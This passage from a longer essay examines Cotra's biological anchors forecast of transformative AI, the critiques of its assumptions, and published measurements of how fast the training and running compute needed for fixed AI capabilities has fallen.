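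Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, which required the largest budget to double about every six months. She then estimated what a company might pay in 2040 for a real chance at TAI. The biggest technology firms held $50 billion to over $100 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion, so a whole project might cost hundreds of billions. Because experiments, data and salaries would take up much of that, she put the final training run at $100 billion.

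Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires a doubling every 2.3 years. The report rounds this to two, while Hadshar lists 2.5. Spending eventually reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, then grows with that GDP at 3% a year. Cotra based this ceiling on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

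She assumed that algorithmic progress halves the required FLOP every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis. Progress is slower for hypotheses with a low requirement because they leave less room for improvement. She spent less time on this input than on any other.

The growth rates multiply together. The table uses the two-year doubling for spending after 2025 and 1.3-fold yearly progress in algorithms, which halves the compute needed about every 2.6 years.

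| Period | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | 4.0× a year | 1.32× | 1.3× | 6.9× |
| 2025 to about 2042 | 1.41× | 1.32× | 1.3× | 2.4× |
| After about 2042 | 1.03× | 1.32× | 1.3× | 1.8× |

In this model, cost follows a simple exponential, but the budget's growth rate changes twice. Most of the early progress toward TAI comes from companies spending more. Once they can't keep doing that, progress slows to about 30% of its initial pace, measured in powers of ten.

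### What the model predicted

A rough calculation for 2050 shows how the pieces fit together. One per cent of American GDP, growing at 3% a year from $233 billion in 2021, would be about $550 billion. A dollar would buy 4 × 10^20 FLOP, so the largest run could use about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Thirty years of better algorithms would make each of those worth about 2,600 FLOP in 2020, for a total of 6 × 10^35. That is far more than the short-horizon median and well short of the long-horizon one. (Cotra's spreadsheet can also limit the total gain from algorithms, which would lower the figure.)

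Cotra's best-guess inputs gave a 46% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050, and 78% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten puts the model's median at 2052. Her own overall forecast was similar, with about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Two years later she moved her median to 2040.

Other inputs gave very different results. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the report put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 18% under best-guess assumptions, 2% under conservative ones and 45% under aggressive ones.

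In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, about risks to humanity. About 30 of them answered questions that corresponded to Cotra's inputs. They expected faster progress in algorithms than she did, with the computing needed halving every 1.6 years, although the question concerned only image recognition. But they expected computing prices to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. With these inputs and Cotra's own distribution for R, Hadshar found a 20% chance of affordable TAI by 2050 and a median of about 2090.

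So two sets of forecasters could share every assumption about the brain and still disagree by 40 years. The largest cause was the difference in their spending forecasts. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates already showed a more expensive one by 2023. Cotra's spending forecast may have seemed reckless in 2022, but it held up comparatively well.

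### How the inputs scored

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a successor to Cotra's model that added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of Davidson's model with five years of data from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied Crox's comparison to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

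The comparison uses effective compute, which Open Philanthropy's account of Davidson's model defines as physical computation multiplied by software quality. According to Alexander's summary, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and hardware prices. They did not account for longer training runs, which added a little growth. Their large error was in algorithms, which improved about 3-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they expected. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies the effective compute from each FLOP by 243, while the slower rate multiplies it by less than four.

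The expected growth of 3.6-fold is a simplification, since growth in Cotra's model falls from 6.9-fold to 2.4-fold in 2025. Crox himself compared 2.5-fold growth in Davidson's model with about 12-fold in the data. The expected figure is also easy to confuse with the measured growth of physical computation, which Alexander also gives as 3.6-fold. The expected 3.6 includes a factor of 1.3 for algorithms, which leaves 2.8 for physical computation.

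An invented example shows how much each error matters. Alexander describes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, for instance from GPT-3's roughly 10^23 FLOP to a requirement of 10^35. If compute grows by a constant multiple each year, the number of years needed to close the gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of that multiple.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
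| Expected growth | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Physical computation corrected | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Counted from 2020, the gap closes in late 2041 at the expected rate and in late 2031 at the measured rate. Correcting only the assumed rate of algorithmic progress removes most of this ten-year difference.

This example does not reproduce the report's median of about 2050 because it uses a single requirement and constant growth. Cotra used a distribution of requirements, with a 10% chance that no anchor is high enough, and assumed that spending growth would slow. On the three-stage path from the earlier table, the same gap closes in about 2047.

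Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which proved far off, relied mainly on a measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match an early image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model, and that such a model might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

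Her caution explains less than a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. Even the unadjusted figure, a 16-month halving, equals 1.7-fold progress a year, which would still have been far too low. Alexander attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task, arguing that by 2020 researchers had already found most of the easy savings on a simple image-recognition problem, while the most advanced AI still had much room to improve.

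The report's assumption about spending may be the next input to prove wrong. It has spending growing only 1.4-fold a year after 2025, but Anthropic's compute spending is still growing fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. The cost of a single training run could be growing more slowly than these company totals, but neither total shows the slowdown that Cotra expected to begin in 2025.

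Crox's rerun of Davidson's model with the new numbers moves the date of AGI from 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth alone moves it to late 2034. Crox also lowered the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate a few per cent of AI research.

### The argument over what went wrong

In his 2021 critique of the report, Yudkowsky also objected to modelling progress in algorithms as a steady percentage improvement. In Alexander's paraphrase, people went from being unable to build an aeroplane in 1900 to being able to in 1920, and a steady improvement in efficiency doesn't describe that change.

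Yudkowsky applied the model to the past. *Bio Anchors* quotes his imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy, in which the model implies that AI methods had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning. If so, researchers using the old techniques with 50 times as much computing power should have been able to match any result of 2021. He considered that absurd because he thought the old techniques would have failed at any plausible scale.

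Cotra had allowed for breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible, though the yearly halving doesn't represent them. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerned assumptions about how TAI would be developed that the report explicitly doesn't make.

Alexander thinks no new paradigm on the scale of Yudkowsky's aeroplane has appeared since then. The closest candidate came around 2024, when developers began to let models compute for much longer before answering, and the length of the tasks AI could complete started to grow faster. Alexander thinks this was too small to explain the report's error. Critics reply that it is just the sort of change Yudkowsky meant, since GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each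 used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critics have a point about the model's design, because a cost curve for training runs leaves out methods that improve results by spending more after training.

Yudkowsky reasoned that if deep learning wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, people would look for something better and probably find it first, so TAI should come sooner than the report predicted whether or not deep learning produced it. Alexander accepts this reasoning. Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than the mechanism he proposed, since the fast progress so far has come from deep learning itself.

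The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a more technical complaint, that the whole model was essentially an assumption that Moore's law would continue. By the report's own numbers, cheaper hardware provides about 14% of the model's progress before 2025, 31% from then until the early 2040s, and almost half after that, measured in powers of ten. The complaint is therefore much stronger for a forecast of 2070 than for one of 2030.

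Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that Cotra had taken her rate for algorithms largely from one paper on image recognition and had "spent time on the wrong things". The rate for algorithms turned out to matter more than Moore's law. The anchors fill most of the report because they are difficult and interesting, but at the measured growth rate, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement changes the date by only three years. In the example above, the error in the growth rate changed it by ten years.

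In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised the report for using fixed values for the halving times of computing prices and algorithms. He thought it should have used distributions that change over time. In the formula for the crossing date, Cotra treated the gap as extremely uncertain but, within any one scenario, treated most of the rates that close it as known exactly.

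If the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, yearly growth of 2-fold, 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold closes it in 40, 22 or 12 years. A forecaster who considered the three rates equally likely but used only the middle one would have had no reason to prepare for the early 2030s. According to Alexander, the report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of 2026. Cotra also published aggressive and conservative versions, but a reader who looked only at the best guess saw none of that uncertainty.

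In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits, and he never wanted an exact date from it. On the report's three-stage path, even the evolution anchor becomes affordable in the early 2070s if algorithms keep improving at the assumed rate. This gives anyone who thinks evolution's computation would be enough a reason to expect TAI this century. TAI could still arrive earlier without contradicting that limit, so the limit is little help to someone deciding what to do before 2035.

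Alexander defends more of the report than that. Computation did drive progress after 2020, efficiency gains did behave like a multiplier, and correcting two inputs gives a forecast that would have looked remarkably good six years later. He also finds that the strange anchors did little damage. The highest and lowest cancel out, and a model that keeps only a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours or days gives almost the same date. (He puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times the report's figure.)

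Other commentators replied in 2026 that the method itself had failed. Multiplying rough guesses works when each guess is nearly right: five factors that are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, typically produce an answer that is wrong by a factor of about five. One guess with no connection to reality ruins the product. Averaging can reduce the noise in several sensible estimates of the same quantity, but it can't make a meaningless estimate sensible. The critics' favourite example is the evolution anchor, whose value comes almost entirely from nematodes. It's hard to see why the number of worms in the soil should affect the cost of building an AI, and the critics think a method that uses such a number gives little reason to trust its other estimates.

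This explains the missed date less convincingly than the error in the rate for algorithms does, because that rate came from ordinary measurements of software, not from biology. It is harder to dismiss as a warning about the requirement, because the data since 2020 test how fast effective compute grows but can't show whether 10^35 FLOP, or any other number, is enough for TAI. Alexander's corrected model gets credit for a date of about 2030 because many people now expect a similar date, but that is agreement between forecasts, not a successful prediction. Crox's rerun needed a requirement about 5,000 times lower than Davidson's to reach that date. He based that requirement on a judgement about how much research current AI can automate, without using the brain.

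## Measured falls in the computation needed for a fixed capability

Researchers measure progress in methods indirectly, because methods don't have list prices as chips do. They fix a level of performance, such as a test score, find the least training compute that reached it in each year, and fit an exponential to the results. Most call the rate of decline algorithmic progress, although better training data can also reduce the compute needed.

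If the required compute falls by a factor of m each year, it halves every

12 × 0.693 / ln(m) months

so a threefold yearly fall means a halving about every 7.6 months. The natural logarithm of m is the amount that better methods add to the decline rate k. Cheaper chips add 0.40 at Epoch AI's 49% a year. The last column of the table combines the two and shows how soon a thousandfold gap between the cost and a flat budget would close.

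| Yearly fall in required compute | Halving time | Added to k | Thousandfold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 32 months | 0.26 | 10.4 years |
| 1.7-fold | 16 months | 0.53 | 7.4 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.10 | 4.6 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.30 | 2.6 years |

Every rate in the table is close to somebody's published estimate.

### Matching an image classifier from 2012

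AlexNet is the neural network that set off the current wave of interest in deep learning. It labels photographs from a large collection called ImageNet, and in 79.1% of cases the right label is among its five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained later networks from published code and noted when each one did as well as AlexNet. The training compute is the FLOP spent on each image, times the number of images, times the number of passes through the collection. AlexNet made 90 passes at 0.77 billion FLOP per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed four passes at 0.39 billion. Both used the same collection, so the saving is

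(90/4) × (0.77/0.39) = 44

which over seven years is the 16-month halving that Cotra started from. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11.

The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. Stopping AlexNet's training after 62 passes, when it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy, would have made the gain 30-fold. Shrinking the adjustments more smoothly during training often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold. The figure also excludes the computation used in the automated search that helped produce EfficientNet's design.

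The required computation fell much faster for other tasks. For translation from English to French, it fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. AlphaZero matched an earlier Go program with an eighth of the computation about a year later. OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 with a fifth of the computation after two months. Hernandez and Brown warn against concluding much from the two game results, because in each case a single team was mostly improving its own system. The halving time for translation is still less than half that for images, and it isn't clear which task AGI resembles more.

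### The eight-month figure for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the estimate that forecasters quote most often. It compares how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next piece of text in standard collections such as WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia. The measure is the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better.

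Few of these models had the same loss, so the researchers couldn't simply line up equal performers as Hernandez and Brown had done. They fitted a formula instead:

loss = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is the date. The exponential terms treat a later model as if it had more parameters and training text than it has. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates, a and b, add up to the yearly gain in compute efficiency.

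The compute required for a fixed capability halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best-fitting versions of the formula gave 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, because early researchers never trained language models with enough compute to allow that comparison.

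The formula also gives every developer in a given year the same efficiency. But some developers have better methods than others, and they decide how much data and computation to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the estimate in either direction. A company with better methods may need less data to lead the market, which makes progress look too fast. If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, progress looks too slow. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

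One comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04 from their historical data. If the difference is taken at face value, they overstated the rate about ninefold, and the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two sets of data differ in many other ways. Six years is probably much too long, but the published confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of error.

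### Newer estimates from Epoch AI

Loss on old text is a poor guide to what recent models can do, and most tests can't replace it because new models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they have no tests in common. Their main method found that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell sixfold a year, and a simpler regression gave 20-fold. A direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave about tenfold a year, with individual cases from twofold to 400-fold.

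Anson Ho, the lead author of both studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is that the computation needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He says he might give a different number on another day. The estimate includes gains from post-training, the later stages in which a model practises on problems and learns to follow instructions. With revised data, the 2024 study's central estimate stayed at about threefold a year, but its 95% interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a range of two- to sixfold, taken from a 2024 study.

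These falls are hard to measure partly because developers rarely publish their training compute, so a handful of models can determine the slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to a 240-million-fold gain in a year. Ho dismisses this result, but smaller distortions from the timing of releases are harder to spot.

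He also finds his own best guess, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient.

### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one piece at a time. The transformer, which nearly all large language models now use, can compare every piece of a passage with the others in parallel.

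Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They swapped older versions of components into a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations saved less than a factor of two each. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from the switch from the LSTM, would give a 21.7-fold gain, but the innovations combined gave only 7.9-fold.

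The experiments left out some innovations, so the researchers took estimates of their reductions in computation from other studies. These were about twofold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. That brings the total to 76-fold, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

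They found most of the missing gain by training both kinds of model at a range of sizes. The results fit two curves, where C is the training compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation grows, so its advantage is larger in bigger training runs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

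A second innovation, a better division of computation between model size and training text, also matters more at larger scales. OpenAI researchers published a rule for this division in 2020, but DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model found that the rule made large models too big for the text they trained on. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this saved a factor of 3.7 at about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate savings of 352-fold from the transformer and 2.6-fold from the other innovations they considered, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of that total, measured in powers of ten. The remaining unexplained factor of 6.5 could come from better data or from innovations they didn't consider.

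The finding for small models was measured directly, but the figure of 3,360 comes from a very long extrapolation. Every experiment used less than about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17. Even with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, a 25% error in either direction in the measured difference between the two exponents could put the total anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and similar effort might have improved the LSTM. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's benefit at only about sevenfold, assuming it was nearly the same at every scale.

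### How the rate depends on the size of the run

The two curves make it possible to calculate how much the switch saves at any scale. Suppose an LSTM reaches some loss with C FLOP. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the transformer's computation gives

saving = C^0.2796 / 4,170

If this switch were the only improvement in methods over a decade, a researcher who compared the first year with the last would calculate the following rates.

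| Compute needed by the LSTM | Saving from the switch | Apparent yearly fall | Apparent halving time | Added to k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 7-fold | 1.2-fold | 42 months | 0.20 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 26-fold | 1.4-fold | 26 months | 0.33 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 340-fold | 1.8-fold | 14 months | 0.58 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,450-fold | 2.3-fold | 10 months | 0.84 |

The last two rows of the table extrapolate the curves far beyond the data, so they are only illustrations. They cover the same decade and the same invention as the first two rows, but the value added to k is up to four times as large. A forecaster therefore can't choose the starting cost C0 and the rate k independently. If AGI needs an enormous training run, small experiments could badly underestimate the savings from better methods.

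In this example, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls only once, when developers adopt the transformer. A real trend can still look smooth because developers train larger models each year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. The same models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

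A forecaster may state the computation needed for AGI in transformer FLOP, as Cotra in effect did by assuming the methods of 2020. That estimate already accounts for the transformer's advantage over older designs. If the forecaster then lowers it at a rate that includes the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, they count part of that advantage twice.

It also means that k and the growth of budgets, g, may not be independent, although the formula for the crossing date adds them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares two measurements based on figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With training runs growing as they did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With computation held at 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, and most of that slower progress came from the switch to transformers.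 A forecaster who expects spending on computation to level off should therefore probably lower k as well.

Forethought also gives a reason for the opposite adjustment. Larger runs may make some innovations easier to notice, because an idea that saves little computation in a small experiment can reduce the computation needed a hundredfold in a large one. Studies of mixture-of-experts models put their advantage at 7-fold or 20-fold at large scales, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold advantage. If more ideas turn out to give large savings at scales that nobody has tried, past progress at small scales is a poor guide to future progress at large ones.

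### What the usual figures combine

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that better methods were making training about four times as efficient each year. That seems to agree well with the eight-month halving and with the threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models that *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence because the three numbers measure different things. He sorts improvements in language models into five groups.

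- Changes to the learning algorithm itself. He credits these with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.
- Methods that let a model handle longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.
- Adjustments to particular chips and training set-ups. These have a ceiling, since a chip can't do more than 100% of the work it is capable of.
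- Better data, including material written by paid experts and text generated by stronger models.
- Changes that give models new abilities, such as training them to reason at length before answering, which he thinks the word "efficiency" doesn't really describe.

Byrnes attributes the eight-month figure mostly to the scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues found. He suspects that Amodei's figure includes some double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and its usage drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get usage back to 60%. They could reasonably claim a 1.5-fold gain, but a forecaster who has already counted all the new chips at 60% would count that gain twice by adding it.

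As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or a halving every nine months, and it looks like strong support for the usual rate. Byrnes suggests this rough breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

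Only the hardware factor comes from a published trend, and he chose the others partly so that the product would fit. The example still shows how a forecaster could count hardware gains twice by attributing the whole fall to algorithmic progress and then adding the effect of cheaper chips.

Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, revised the essay after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen innovations in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) that alone roughly halves the computation needed. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the paper covered only innovations up to mid-2023. Byrnes then raised his estimate for the learning algorithm from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10.

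The same critic pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model family that used about a tenth of the computation of two 2023 families to reach the same score on one test. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, so the advantage may have come from the data. Neither could settle the question, because nobody has trained Gopher's design on the other families' data.

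Another reader questioned the last group, arguing that if training a model to reason lets it match a much larger model without that training, this is a saving in computation like any other. I find this persuasive for a cost curve, which should include anything that makes the target cheaper to reach.

 

A third objection supports the eight-month figure. The 2024 study included many models of different sizes from after 2018, so if later models had been no better than earlier ones of the same size, the fit should have found no progress. But the largest models are also mostly the latest, so the effects of size and date are hard to separate. Ho accepts that his 2024 method ignored scale dependence, and he takes Gundlach and colleagues' explanation seriously despite the long extrapolation.

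### How much comes from better data

Training data have changed more visibly than model designs. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while developers now filter text from the whole web and pay experts to write examples. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared how much data and model design had each contributed to progress. They took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy question sets.

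Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, or 1.51-fold a year. Moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24-fold a year. Changing both together cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold from multiplying the two savings. As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, estimating the total from separate improvements exaggerates it.

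A yearly gain of 1.57-fold is far below Ho's tenfold, but the experiment covers only the first stage of training, at a small scale, with no synthetic data or expert-written material. Patel and Han also think that the main value of better designs was to make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits. A comparison of small runs can't detect this benefit. On the other hand, careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from poorer text too. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), found a similar rate of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

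The source of the gain matters for a forecast because data may not keep improving in the same way. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can improve the data only up to a limit. Synthetic data might remove that limit, but they didn't test it.

Some gains from better data also leave out computation that somebody else has done. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a model called BERT with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, and the first AGI project will have no earlier AGI to learn from.

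### A rate for something nobody has built

Measurements of the falling computation needed to match AlexNet's score begin with AlexNet itself, whereas the cost curve for AGI covers the years before the first success. Hernandez and Brown think efficiency often improves faster in that earlier period. They suggest that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play video games, to match AlphaGo at Go might have taken 1,000 or more times as much computation as AlphaGo used. Charts of falling training costs omit that saving because nobody would have paid for the more expensive run.

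If AGI needs advances of that kind, a k taken from existing benchmarks could be much too low. It could also be too high because, as Cotra argued, researchers can aim directly at a benchmark, but nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

The measurements also cover only final training runs, but finding an innovation that makes the final run ten times cheaper may take years of expensive experiments. Its effect on the total cost could be small for the project that discovers it and large for the next one. If final runs are 10% of a project's spending on computation, close to OpenAI's share in 2024, and the experiments cost the same as before, making final runs ten times cheaper lowers that spending by only 9%.

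## Why repeating a result costs less than achieving it first

In 2019 OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2 on 32 of Google's AI chips, which ran for a week. Each chip rented for $8 an hour, so the run cost about

32 chips × 168 hours × $8 = $43,000

Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, similarly breaks down the $73 that nanochat needed to beat GPT-2 into about three hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost has fallen about 2.5-fold a year.

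This is catch-up progress, the fall in the cost of matching a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress means efficiency gains that help a developer reach a capability for the first time. Measuring it for GPT-2 would require knowing what the same score would have cost in 2016, when no model came close. Nobody tried to reach that score then, so there is no 2016 cost to compare with the $43,000. A forecast of the first AGI needs the rate of frontier progress, but nearly all the published rates measure catch-up progress.

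Both of Karpathy's prices cover a single successful run. The $43,000 excludes OpenAI's experiments, and the $73 excludes Karpathy's earlier attempts and the work behind modded-nanogpt, a public project that supplied many of the improvements.

### A 60-fold fall in one year

In December 2025, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation) published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates catch-up progress for models from 2023 to 2025. It measures progress in FLOP instead of dollars, so cheaper chips don't affect the result.

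The author took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index averages ten tests. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), the author listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and then fitted a straight line:

log10(least compute needed) = a − b·t

Here t is the date in years, and b is the number of powers of ten by which the requirement falls each year. The median b was 1.21, which is a 16-fold yearly fall, or a halving every 2.9 months. Giving more weight to the thresholds the author trusted most produced an average of 1.76, which is a 57-fold yearly fall (rounded to 60 in the title), or a halving every two months.

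The rate of decline varies greatly between thresholds. The compute required to reach a score of 50 fell 2.1-fold a year, while the compute required to reach 45 fell almost 30,000-fold. The trend for 45 begins in February 2025 with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with much less compute. This happened because Grok 3 had used far more compute than it needed, not because training had become ten times as efficient in a week. Without the 45 threshold, the author's weights give a fall of about 25-fold instead of 57-fold.

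The author's own forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, lower than the headline figure, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

A critic in the comments gave two reasons why even this might be too high. First, developers increasingly tune their models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a newer model may be less capable than its score suggests. Second, the index includes newer kinds of task, such as operating software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023.

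The other objection concerns reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. It can raise scores for little extra training compute, but the model then costs more to use. In the author's own example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute. But it wrote about seven times as much text while taking the index's tests, and running them cost roughly $38 instead of $3.40, an 11-fold increase.

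The author replies that running costs are usually too small to matter for the most dangerous uses, and cites a study in which AI systems broke into software for about $24 per successful attack. The critic thinks running costs do matter for ordinary economic work. The critic's view is better for AGI, since an AGI project may have to run its model an enormous number of times during training and testing. Even so, the critic forecast a 13-fold fall for the same year. Both expected a much faster fall than the threefold rate from the older language-model study.

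### The falling price of using a model

Prices for using AI systems have fallen at similar speeds. Epoch AI found in 2025 that, across six tests, the price of matching an earlier model's score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat its score at $0.12. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were the most recent, so they might not last.

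The newer estimate is near the bottom of that range. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given score on five tests has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year (0.53^4), which is a 13-fold fall. The cost of a particular result can fall much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that a 75% score on the science questions cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, while the average rate would have given less than 50-fold.

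The price per token can mislead because newer models often write far more tokens to answer the same question, so *The Price of Progress* multiplies it by the number of tokens each model used. By this measure, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025.

The study uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, to estimate the effect of competition. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than the cost of the chips. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open models, the difference probably comes from shrinking profit margins. The study then divides the decline for open models by the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year, and attributes the rest to better algorithms. The table shows the results for science questions (GPQA Diamond) and competition mathematics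 problems (AIME). The three factors in each row multiply to give the total.

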